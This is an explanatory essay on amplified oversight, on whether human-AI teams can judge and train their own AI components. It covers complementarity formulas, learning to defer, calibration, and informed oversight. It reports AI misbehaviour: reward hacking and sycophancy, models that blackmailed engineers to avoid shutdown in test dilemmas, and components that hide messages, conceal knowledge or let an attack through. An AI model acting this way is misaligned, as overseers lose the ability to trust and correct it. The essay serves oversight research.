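# Using human-AI hybrids to test and align their own AI components

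## The argument and its premises

People who build AI systems have to judge what those systems do, both to decide whether to release them and to train them to do better. Judging gets harder as the systems take on work that their judges could not do. One proposed remedy is for a person and some AI systems to judge together, as a human-AI hybrid. If the hybrid is more capable than any of its AI components, perhaps it can test and train those components even where the person alone could not. Researchers call this line of work amplified oversight or scalable oversight.

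Suppose a language model takes a few minutes to write a forty-page report on the health effects of a pesticide, with three hundred factual claims and a long bibliography. A toxicologist cannot check it in an afternoon. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reading such a report takes less effort than tracing which passage supports which sentence, what the report ignored and where the evidence conflicts. Now suppose the toxicologist has a day, a search tool and six more copies of the same model. One copy lists the claims, four look up the source of each and quote the relevant passage, and another searches for papers that disagree. The toxicologist reads the forty or so claims where something fails to match. Together, they might well produce a better list of errors than either the toxicologist or a single copy would have produced alone.

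Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this in *DeepFact*. They had research models write reports on questions from PhD-level specialists' own fields, where checking one claim can take hours. Among the claims, they hid some whose truth they already knew. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed an AI fact-checker's evidence wherever it disagreed with the existing verdict. After they repeated this with two stronger fact-checkers, accuracy reached 90.9%. A breakdown of one such review implies that the AI alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims and the specialist reviewing its evidence on about 80%, so the pair did better than either alone. However, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so anyone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists also looked at the disputed claims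 several times, which may account for some of the gain.

### Training a model and testing it

Developers train most large language models partly on human feedback, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those scores. An automatic procedure then gradually adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. RLHF is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. For the same reason, this stage of training has no standard of goodness beyond the judges' reactions.

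A judge who is fooled therefore reinforces the behaviour that fooled them. If the toxicologist, pressed for time, gives high marks to reports with dense citations, and some of those citations are invented, the adjustment strengthens whatever produced the inventions along with everything else in the report. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback rewards behaviour that looks good on the surface, such as misleading information or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that people who are misinformed about a question will reward the wrong answer, and so train deception without meaning to.

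CeSIA's textbook chapter *Oversight* distinguishes evaluation, which checks how well a system did after it finished a task, from feedback, which is the information a system learns from. A wrong verdict in testing does not change the model and does harm only through the decisions people base on it, whereas a wrong verdict in training changes the model in the direction of the error. Repeated many thousands of times, that adjustment becomes, in effect, a search for whatever the judge gets wrong.

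Anthropic's testing of Claude 4 fed back into training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family on which the company ran an alignment assessment during training. Among other problems, the assessment found that the models tended to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, like those in which models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Testing uncovered this tendency, but removing it required changes to the training. The line between testing and training blurs if a developer keeps retraining until the tests find no problems, because the developer is then using the tests to select the model. Karnofsky raises this worry even about tests that examine a model's internal workings, since if developers discard every system that looks unsafe, the remaining systems may only look safe.

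### Five premises

It is a longer step than it seems from "the hybrid is more capable" to "the hybrid can keep its own components aligned", where an aligned system is one that tries to do what the people it serves intend. The argument needs five premises:

1. The hybrid outperforms each of its AI components.
2. A system that outperforms a component can tell that component's good behaviour from its bad.
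3. The components' own faults do not carry into the hybrid's verdict.
4. People can turn the verdicts into training or release decisions that leave the next model aligned.
5. All this stays true as models improve.

The first premise is about how well the hybrid judges. If a toxicologist overrules the copies whenever they are right, the hybrid judges worse than a single copy, however useful the same team might be for writing reports.

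Even a hybrid with a real advantage may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this problem for a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action $y$ and receives a reward $B(y)$, but B cares about the action's value, $U(y)$. Rewarding A works as intended if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict whether B's score will be too high or too low. That condition is hard to meet even when B is smarter than A. If A writes a toxicology report, B may know far more toxicology than A and still not know how A arrived at the report, or which studies A found and left out.

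The third premise is that copies of a model share its flaws. If the model that wrote the report misreads a certain kind of statistical table, six more copies will probably misread it too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If training had produced a habit of concealment, that would be worse, since every copy doing the checking would share it.

Even if the verdict on the report is right, somebody still has to act on it, and the action has to have the intended effect. Training on a few thousand correct verdicts might produce a model that is honest in general, or one that is honest only about the sort of thing this hybrid checks. Karnofsky adds that good behaviour while people are in control is weak evidence about behaviour when they are not, which is a problem for release decisions as well as for training.

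Better models affect the last premise in two opposing ways. They write reports that are harder to check, but they are also better at checking. Whether the hybrid keeps its lead depends on which effect is larger.

### Where the hybrid's advantage comes from

The toxicologist's day mixed two advantages that are easy to run together.

One premise is that people and models make different mistakes. If the model is wrong on thirty of the three hundred claims and the toxicologist would have got twelve of those right, then always picking the better answer corrects twelve claims. If the toxicologist gets the same thirty wrong, picking between their answers corrects none. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, both build on this idea. Both found it hard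 to exploit, because someone has to know which answer to pick. Shi and colleagues, the more recent of the two, found considerable room for improvement over either source alone but call achieving it an open challenge.

The hybrid's other advantage is that it had more resources. The copy that wrote the report had minutes, while the hybrid had a day, a search tool and seven copies, including the author. These resources don't depend on the toxicologist. If another copy handed out the work and collected the results instead, the group would still have more searches and more chances to catch a mistake than the author had.

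Huang and colleagues also have evidence of this kind. They repeated their procedure without people, letting one AI fact-checker review another's verdicts and choose between those and its own. In every pairing, the result beat the reviewed fact-checker working alone. When their two strongest fact-checkers reviewed each other, the result beat both, whichever did the reviewing. It made little difference whether the stronger system reviewed the weaker or the reverse, and the researchers conclude that the available evidence limited performance more than skill in weighing it did.

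So a hybrid can still outperform its components long after the person in it has stopped contributing. The first premise therefore still holds, but supervision now depends far more on the third, because no outside judgement remains in the system. Extra copies and hours catch errors that a model makes only some of the time. They do much less about errors that every copy makes every time, or that the copies detect and do not report. Xu and colleagues list shared blind spots among the weaknesses of AI overseers, along with vulnerability to deceptive inputs and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in its judge's scoring.

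At that point, supervision depends on already having a reason to trust the copies, and the hybrid's greater capability cannot provide that reason. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts from this situation. It treats handing safety work over to AIs as requiring a specified level of capability and a specified degree of alignment, with tests for each. It leaves people in control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

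### Who has made the argument

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, presented the argument as a way to train AI. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he described starting with a weak AI that a person can train unaided because the person is smarter. As the AI catches up, the person oversees it better by using several copies of it as assistants. The hope is that the person with these assistants will "always be smarter than the AI they're trying to train". *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, describes a human $H$ working with many copies of a model $A$ and aids such as external memory. This larger system, called $\text{Amplify}(H, A)$, then replaces $H$ as the trainer of the next model.

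In Cotra's example, the first model only imitates $H$ and has no abilities that $H$ lacks, but it runs faster and many copies can run at once. Christiano's version therefore needs only spending and would work, if it works, with a model that makes exactly the mistakes a person makes. He also accepts a consequence of this, telling 80,000 Hours that by the end of training a superintelligent system, the human's role becomes minimal and copies of the AI oversee it. The argument depends mainly on alignment surviving each step, which Cotra lists as a condition twice, once for combining the copies and once for training a fast model on the results. The argument also requires that at least some people can keep extending their abilities without limit by delegating to assistants.

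Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar came to the idea of human-AI hybrids differently, through a forecast. In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), they divide the history of any field of work into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AIs. In the cyborg period, the two are comparably powerful but have different strengths, so human-AI teams outperform both. In the AI period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". They expect different fields to make these transitions at different times, and think some may never reach the AI period. They argue that the cyborg period may be short but still decisive, because human-AI teams will have more power than people had before, and because key decisions about deploying AI will probably be made during it.

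This forecast is hard to reconcile with the premise that the arrangement lasts. It also raises the question of how a person could make a team worse when the team could ignore them. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* answers that if human advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, and nobody can reliably identify the other 0.1%, taking the advice does more harm than good. The commenter also suggests asking how best to divide a $1,000 budget between human and AI labour. The AI period has arrived when the best split spends nothing on human labour. By that test, a person can be useless even in a team that easily outperforms a single copy of the AI model it uses.

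*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, builds on the idea that people and AIs make different mistakes. The researchers aim for a better signal for training, evaluating and monitoring models than people or AIs could give alone, and they achieved this on one fact-checking task. They use two methods. Hybridisation combines separate human and AI judgements, while rater assistance shows a human judge some AI output before the judge decides. This advantage disappears once the person has nothing to add, so the researchers, unlike Christiano, need reasons to expect that people will stay useful.

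### Why keep a person in the hybrid

Jain and colleagues give three reasons. The first concerns capabilities. AI ability is uneven, so a system that is better than people overall may still fail on problems where people do not. A mixed team may also be harder to game, since a trick has to work on both the AI and the person. The second concerns values. Human values keep changing, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in entirely new situations without consulting them. The third concerns trust. A capable AI might scheme and sabotage the rating process. People can do that too, but societies have long experience of deciding when to trust people and guarding against bad actors.

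The capabilities reason depends on an uncertain prediction, and each new model could weaken it. The other two reasons do not require the person to be more accurate than an AI about toxicology or any other subject it might master.

The claim about human values drew the sharpest reply. In the post that presented the work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AIs on questions of human values. Charlie Steiner disagreed in a comment in the *Human-AI Complementarity* thread on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answer when asked to reflect on it. He also expected AIs to become so good at predicting people that no safety plan should depend on AIs being bad at it.

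Sophie Bridgers, answering for the team, gave up the word "accurate" but kept the underlying claim that people are the source of information about human values, and that an action is not aligned with those values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. She imagined a process in which people would deliberate over a series of questions and an AI would draft a constitution (a set of principles for an AI to follow) from their answers. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI would challenge criticisms that contradicted each other.

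Steiner agreed about the source but rejected most of the rest. He thought trying to make people more accurate was doomed, because their conclusions shift with what they happen to have read and how someone frames the question. He would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to such inconsistency. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is also a physical system, so an AI that predicts physical systems well could predict the committee's response and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. He thought a real committee would also be more exposed to manipulation.

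Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Checking it would require some human input. If it passed, people could give less input afterwards, but some would still be needed because values change and systems drift. An AI that predicts people perfectly might also deceive them, or behave differently once deployed.

Bridgers seems right on the narrow point. A predicted committee is one more AI component, and relying on it before comparing it with real committees assumes what oversight has to establish. But the comparison covers only the kinds of question that real committees have considered, and when a question is beyond the committee's ability, even a perfect prediction repeats the committee's mistake. Steiner's complaint about human inconsistency still applies there, whether the committee is real or predicted. Prediction could replace most of the meetings, but some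 would still have to take place, on cases chosen by someone other than the AI doing the predicting.

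## Theory: when a person and an AI together outperform either

A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* argued that a chess player with an engine cannot be weaker than the engine, because the player can always play the engine's move. By the same argument, a person can never make an AI system worse. The toxicologist, for example, can always sign the AI's verdict.

Kulveit objected that the team may not be able to tell when to ignore the person. Suppose the person and the AI disagree on 1,000 items and the person is right on only one. Even a good filter, which accepts the person's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 1% of the time when it is wrong, would on average gain 0.9 correct answers and lose about ten. To break even, it would have to accept fewer than one in 1,100 of the person's wrong answers.

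A team can avoid this loss by ignoring the person, but then it only equals the AI, and the first premise requires it to do better. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when people in experiments improve with advice from a more accurate AI, they could have improved by always following it. The improvement therefore leaves open why a person should be involved.

### Opportunity and risk

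Shi and colleagues give definitions that make the problem precise. Let $A = 1$ if the AI answers an item correctly and $A = 0$ if it does not, and let $H$ record the same for the person. The opportunity $\Omega$ is the share of items on which only the person is right, and the risk $R$ is the share on which only the AI is right:

$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1).$$

Let $B$ be the share of items that both get right. The AI's accuracy is then $B + R$ and the person's is $B + \Omega$. A perfect selector, which takes the correct answer whenever either source has it, scores $B + R + \Omega$. Its gain over the better source is therefore

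$$(B + R + \Omega) - (B + \max\{\Omega, R\}) = \min\{\Omega, R\}.$$

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the AI gets 80 right and the person 70. Both are right on 60, only the AI on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. A perfect selector, which always picks the right answer when either has it, scores 90, 10 more than the AI. But on yes-or-no questions, knowing which of two conflicting answers is right amounts to knowing the answer, so a perfect selector would not need the person or the AI.

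A real selector makes mistakes. The team's score is the AI's score, plus the AI errors the selector corrects, minus the correct AI answers it replaces with wrong ones. If the selector picks the person on 15 of the 30 disputed items and is right to do so on 6, the team scores $80 + 6 - 9 = 77$, which beats the person alone but not the AI. To beat the AI, more than half of the selector's overrides must be right. Here 40% are, compared with a third if it overrode at random.

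More generally, suppose the selector takes the person's answer on a fraction $t$ of the items where only the person is right, and on a fraction $f$ of those where only the AI is right. It improves on the AI only if

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{R}{\Omega}.$$

In the example, $t/f$ is $0.6/0.45$, or about 1.3, and $R/\Omega$ is 2, while in Kulveit's case $R/\Omega$ is 999. If a new model gets more items right and the person does not improve, $R/\Omega$ usually rises, so a selector that helped with the old model may do harm with the new one. The possible gain also shrinks, because the opportunity cannot exceed the AI's error rate.

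Accuracy alone does not determine the ceiling. Sources that score 80 and 70 could have a perfect selector anywhere from 80, if the person misses everything the AI misses, to 100, if they never miss the same item. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap by how much more often both are wrong than they would be if their errors were independent:

$$C_{\text{err}} = \Pr(H=0, A=0) - \Pr(H=0)\Pr(A=0).$$

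Here that is $0.10 - 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.04$. With the accuracies fixed, increasing $C_{\text{err}}$ reduces the opportunity and the risk by the same amount. If the errors were independent, the opportunity would be 14 items and the ceiling would be 94.

This ceiling applies only to teams that choose between two finished answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity more broadly, so that a team which exchanges information may settle on an answer neither member proposed. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record three verdicts for each item: the person's unaided one, the AI's and the team's. Each verdict can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns, including one where both members are wrong and the team is right. For example, a toxicologist and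 an AI might each misread a study and discover their mistakes when they compare their readings. They might also abandon an answer that both had right, so discussion can make the team less accurate than either member as well as more accurate than the ceiling for choosing between their answers.

### How assistance can lower the ceiling

Now suppose the person sees some of the AI's work before answering. The AI's own answers stay the same.

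| Items out of 100 | Person unaided | Person assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 72 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 8 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 |
| Neither right | 10 | 16 |
| **Person's score** | **70** | **76** |
| **AI's score** | **80** | **80** |
| **Perfect selector's score** | **90** | **84** |

The assistance has raised the person's accuracy by six points but lowered the ceiling on the pair's accuracy by the same amount, because the person now agrees with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. On the 80 items the AI gets right, the person's accuracy has risen from 75% to 90%. On the 20 it gets wrong, where an overseer matters most, the person's accuracy has fallen from 50% to 20%. Researchers who measured only the person's overall accuracy would count the assistance as a success.

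For this reason, Shi and colleagues recommend reporting these two accuracies separately. Their own assisted raters showed the same pattern. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a related problem that they call a "dominance trap". Users corrected the AI less when it was much more accurate than they were, and the combination could lose its advantage.

The ratio of risk to opportunity in the example is still two to one, so a selector would need to be as good as before but would gain less than half as much. One remedy is to record the person's unaided answer before showing any advice, so that the selector can still use the ten corrections that only the unaided person would have made. Shi and colleagues suggest trying this order, though it requires two judgements on each item.

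### Choosing whom to follow

Machine-learning researchers study the selection problem under the name "learning to defer", which means training a system to either answer an item itself or pass it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule. For each item $x$, compare the AI's chance of being right, $p_A(x)$, with the expert's, $p_H(x)$, and defer if the expert's is at least as high. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the rule to several experts: follow whichever source is most likely to be right. With one AI and one person, the rule's accuracy is

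$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{p_A(x),\, p_H(x)\}\big].$$

A team that knows how reliable the person and the AI are on each kind of item can use the answer from whichever is more reliable. The team is then at least as accurate as either alone, so adding a person cannot make it less accurate. It is more accurate than both if the person is more reliable on some items and the AI on others.

To learn those probabilities, a developer needs the person's answers to items whose correct answers are known. This requirement is reasonable for ordinary prediction tasks but harder to meet in oversight, where the hybrid is supposed to judge work that nobody could otherwise check. The items with known answers may be the easier ones, and the person's reliability on them may be a poor predictor of their reliability on the rest.

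Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to train the AI first and add the selector later. In their example, an expert perfectly classifies the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI can learn only a simple boundary. An AI trained on all the cases fits neither group well, but one trained together with the selector can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. The best AI for a team may therefore be less accurate on its own than another AI the developer could have trained.

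### Calibration and discrimination

In practice, selectors often rely on confidence scores. A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

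The unaided person answers 70 of the 100 items correctly and the AI answers 80, so both are perfectly calibrated if they report 70% and 80% confidence on every item. A selector that follows the more confident source will then choose the AI every time and score 80, because the confidence reports don't indicate which twenty of the AI's answers are wrong.

Suppose instead that the AI reports 96% confidence on 75 items, of which it gets 72 right, and 32% on the other 25, of which it gets 8 right. It is still calibrated and scores 80, but its AUROC is now about 0.88. The selector uses the person's answers on the 25 low-confidence items. If those include 9 of the 10 items that only the person gets right and 2 that only the AI gets right, the team scores $80 + 9 - 2 = 87$.

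If the AI had reported 99% and 90% instead of 96% and 32%, it would have separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, but the selector would never have turned to the person. Recalibration fixes this by converting the 90% to 32%, but it can't help if an AI reports the same number every time. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) found this limit in groups of AI agents where confidence determines which agent speaks. In its main test, recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.278 to 0.008, but the paper concludes that "scale repair cannot create a missing routing signal". In two settings with Google's Gemma models, following the most confident agent was 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than choosing at random among valid candidates.

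The stated confidence of current models separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well. Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. The human committees had an AUROC of 0.64, with agreement among raters used as the score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce that rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. A person who had to review everything withheld would mostly be confirming correct answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the model must withhold about 28% of its correct answers.

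Improving one property may also worsen the other. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared ways of scoring a model's answers and found a consistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration.

### When confidence points the wrong way

Even two sources that are both calibrated and both better than chance at recognising their own errors can do badly together. Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

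| Items | AI | Person | More confident source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | right, 90% confident | right, 90% confident | right |
| 80 | wrong, 90% confident | right, 60% confident | wrong |
| 80 | right, 60% confident | wrong, 90% confident | wrong |
| 40 | right, 60% confident | right, 60% confident | right |
| 80 | wrong, 60% confident | wrong, 60% confident | wrong |

Each source is right on 720 of its 800 high-confidence answers and 120 of its 200 low-confidence ones, so both are calibrated, and each scores 84%. Following the more confident source scores 76%, because that source is wrong whenever the two disagree, while following the less confident one scores 92%. Checking the two records separately would not reveal this.

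Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict either follows the same source essentially every time or, in some situation, does worse than the least accurate source. This includes averaging, majority voting and following the most confident source. Such rules can fail because calibration is an average over all items. An AI may be right on 90% of its confident answers but wrong on all the ones the person disputes.

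The theorem shows that calibration alone cannot guarantee a gain, but it does not show that these situations are common. Peng and colleagues identify what else could guarantee one. One possibility is independence between the sources, which nobody can generally ensure for a person and an AI. Another is data on how the sources behave together, which learning-to-defer methods use.

A further exception applies if the person overrules the AI only when completely certain, and is never wrong when certain. The team then cannot do worse than the AI. Being 95% sure does not guarantee this. Campagner and colleagues discuss the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" cases, in which human judgement correctly identifies an algorithm's mistake. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the person using it has learned that he has just broken his leg. A toxicologist is in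 much the same position after opening a cited paper and finding that the quoted sentence is not there. Such cases offer the safest gains, but they cover only errors for which a person can find decisive evidence.

### How similar the two sources must be

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) works out how accuracy and correlation trade off when the team combines graded scores instead of choosing one answer. It examines whether a person and a machine together outperform both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This comparison is closer to Kulveit's question of how to divide a budget than a comparison with a single AI is, since the money for a person could pay for another model.

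In their model, each source gives every possible label a noisy score. Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ be how far the correct label's score stands above the others on average, in units of the noise, for the person and the machine. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two sources' scores. A pair's accuracy rises with a quantity $r$:

$$r_{HH} = d_H\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{HH}}}, \qquad r_{MM} = d_M\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{MM}}},$$

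$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\rho_{HM}\,d_H d_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}.$$

The mixed pair performs best if $r_{HM}$ is larger than both $r_{HH}$ and $r_{MM}$. High correlation between two machines therefore favours pairing a machine with a person, while a large gap in strength between people and machines favours using two of the stronger kind.

Steyvers and colleagues tested this on 4,800 distorted photographs, using about 29,000 classifications by 145 people and five types of neural network. The scores of people and networks correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Mixed pairs beat pairs of people and pairs of networks only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Confidence helped considerably. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs scored 63.6% when the model combining their answers used neither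 source's confidence nor any correction for typical errors on particular labels, and 74.8% when it used all of these.

The formulas give a narrow band. With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their prediction (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of machines), two machines outperform the mixed pair once $d_M$ is more than about 1.4 times $d_H$. If the person's and machine's scores were uncorrelated, the threshold would be about 2.4 times $d_H$. These thresholds come from image classifiers and will differ for language models judging reports, but some such limit exists whenever the machines' scores are positively correlated.

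The comparison with a single machine is more favourable to the person. The same formulas give

$$r_{HM}^2 - d_M^2 = \frac{(d_H - \rho_{HM}\,d_M)^2}{1-\rho_{HM}^2},$$

which is never negative. A team that knows the strengths and correlations can therefore always avoid losing by adding a person, and it gains unless $d_H$ exactly equals $\rho_{HM}\,d_M$. Just past the 1.4 threshold, the person still improves on a single machine, but a second machine would improve on it more.

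## Theory: whether being more capable is enough to supervise

Suppose the toxicologist and the AI copies together judge reports better than any single copy can. They still have to rate a report that one of those copies wrote, and their rating has to reward good work. Christiano's argument that they can do this depends more on what the overseer knows than on how capable it is.

### Why a well-informed rating is a good target

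As before, a component A takes an action $y$ worth $U(y)$, and an overseer B rates it $B(y)$. Let $I_A$ be everything A knows when it acts, and $I_B$ everything B knows when it rates the action. B's rating is its best estimate of the value:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid I_B].$$

A wants only a high rating, so it picks the action with the highest expected rating. Now suppose that B knows everything A knows and perhaps more, and that the two would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. If A averages B's possible ratings over the facts that only B knows, the result is A's own estimate of the action's value:

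$$\mathbb{E}[B(y)\mid I_A] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid I_B]\,\big|\,I_A\big] = \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid I_A].$$

So, as far as A can tell, the action that will earn the highest rating is also the best one. This works even if A doesn't care about toxicology.

The equation fails as soon as A has relevant information that B lacks. Suppose the copy writing the report finds that a journal has retracted one of its main sources. A report that relies on this source deserves 3 out of 10, but an overseer who has not seen the retraction will give it 8. A report without the source deserves 6 and will get 6, so the copy gets a higher score by handing in the worse report.

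A hybrid can search for retractions itself once someone thinks of doing so. Cases are harder when A came across a fact with little effort but B would have to search an enormous space to find it. The general difficulty, as Arbital describes it, is that while choosing an action, A may think thoughts that B does not.

B could give low marks to any action it does not understand, but this rule would prevent A from ever taking actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover. The rule also has no clear boundary, because every action has some consequences that B has not traced.

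### Answers that a smarter overseer cannot judge

One of Arbital's examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A solves it and submits part of the grid, which counts as good if it fits some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably differ from A's, so B can't use it to tell whether A's part can be completed. A computer can quickly search for a completion of an ordinary nine-by-nine grid, but the search may be infeasible on much larger grids.

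Another example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, for instance, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. In this example, a string is "marked" if SHA-256 produces it from an input of three 1s followed by at most 100 more bits. A can make a marked string almost instantly by choosing such an input and running the function. B might have to try about $2^{101}$ inputs to recognise one. Being smarter than A does not help B unless B can break SHA-256.

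If the task is to produce a marked string, A can hand in the input as well, and B can check it. If the task is to produce an unmarked string, A should choose 256 bits at random, since the chance of accidentally choosing a marked string is about $2^{-155}$. But B cannot distinguish the result from a marked string, and A has no way to prove that it is unmarked. The input would be a short proof that a string is marked, but an A that made a marked string on purpose has no reason to reveal it. Arbital considers rewarding A for choosing its string in a provably random way, but doubts that this would carry over to very different problems.

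Christiano gives the example of an AI asked to make original art. Even an overseer who is an excellent critic may not recognise a copy of an obscure painting. Another example, from Arbital, is an AI that draws cats and is not supposed to hide messages in the pictures. If the overseer cannot detect a hidden message, it has to give a picture the same score with or without one, so its scores do not discourage the AI from hiding messages.

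Christiano sorts such cases by whether the component could prove that its answer is good, or whether only a bad answer has a short proof:

| The task | Short proof that the answer is good | Short proof that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The completed grid | None in general |
| A marked string | The input | None known |
| An unmarked string | None known | The input |
| An original painting | None | The painting it copies |
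| A picture with no hidden message | None | The message and the way to extract it |

When good answers have short proofs, the overseer can refuse to credit any answer that lacks one. The toxicologist, for example, can demand a quotation and a page number for every claim in the report. But the claim that the report leaves out no important study is like the unmarked string, in that it has no short proof even though a single omitted study would disprove it. Much of what people fear from a misaligned system raises the same problem, because there is no short proof that a program has no back door or that the system has no undisclosed plans.

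### X and only X

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher long pessimistic about alignment, made a related point in a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach. Suppose a developer trains an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. The developer can easily run the program on many scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the AI accordingly. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals, which would not change its score. Verifying that something does X is much easier than verifying that its maker optimised it only for X. Yudkowsky expected this to put careful developers at a disadvantage, because a careless one could train using only the easy test.

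Christiano agreed that rewarding X can produce a system that also pursues Y. He argued that a smarter overseer with suitable insight into the component's reasoning should be able to tell that an action was optimised for an undesirable side effect. Developers would also need to find the situations in which the component is especially likely to behave badly, or understand its internals well enough to rule them out. He thought both problems were hard but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

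In the first part of this answer, the insight matters more than the intelligence. An overseer who can see that the AI was thinking about phone signals knows where to look in the program. Without that, even a very clever overseer has to anticipate every Y that the AI might have thought of. (Yudkowsky also doubted that a system made of aligned parts would itself be aligned, which is a separate objection.)

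### Finding out what the component knows

The most direct remedy is to let B see A's reasoning as well as its answer. B could then identify a marked string immediately from a log showing that A ran SHA-256 on a suitable input. Arbital cautions that this requires B to understand something about how A's mind works, and that a remedy that assumed less would be better. How much B can see also depends on where A's knowledge is stored. An overseer can check which paintings an AI artist looks up in an external memory, but if training has stored a painting in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the AI can reproduce it without looking anything up.

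Christiano therefore suggested that the component share weights with a second model that explains the component's actions. The explainer would then have access to whatever the weights contain, but the overseer would still have to get the explainer to disclose it. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to produce an action and an explanation together, and rewarding it for the sum of the action's rating and the explanation's informativeness. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose a copied painting earns 8 with no explanation. If a confession earns 3 for informativeness but cuts the painting's rating to 1, the agent loses four points by confessing. The overseer could reward explanations more, but the agent might then benefit from doing things that need a lot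 of explaining.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* offers another remedy. It assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints such that at least one would expose any given concealment. The overseer then tries a hint at random. If this catches a concealment with probability $p$, and concealment gains the agent $G$, a penalty larger than $G/p$ makes the agent worse off on average for concealing. Such a penalty is workable when $p$ is one in a hundred. For a marked string, where each hint is a possible input, the penalty might have to be $2^{101}$ times the gain. An agent would never encounter such a penalty in training, so it would have to infer that the penalty exists. Saunders therefore assumes that the agent has a correct model of the reward scheme.

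Christiano later required that the overseer know every fact the model knows, which was the condition behind the positive case. The overseer does not have to understand everything about how the model works, but seeing the same inputs as the model is not enough. For example, an AI defending a computer network might recognise an attack in the incoming traffic and deliberately let it through. An overseer who watched the same traffic without knowing what it meant would see nothing wrong.

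The requirement describes successful oversight but not how to achieve it. It also leaves a gap, because training can reinforce behavior that exploits the overseer's mistakes even when the component isn't looking for them. For example, training might reinforce a phrase that happens to make the overseer careless. The component has no information about this effect, so the overseer can't learn of it from the component.

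### Debate

A short proof of a flaw is only useful if someone has a reason to supply it. "AI safety via debate," a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes giving a second AI that reason. One AI defends an answer, the second attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. Each AI's reward is the other's loss. If the pesticide report leaves out an important study, the second AI can win by naming it, and the toxicologist only has to read that study.

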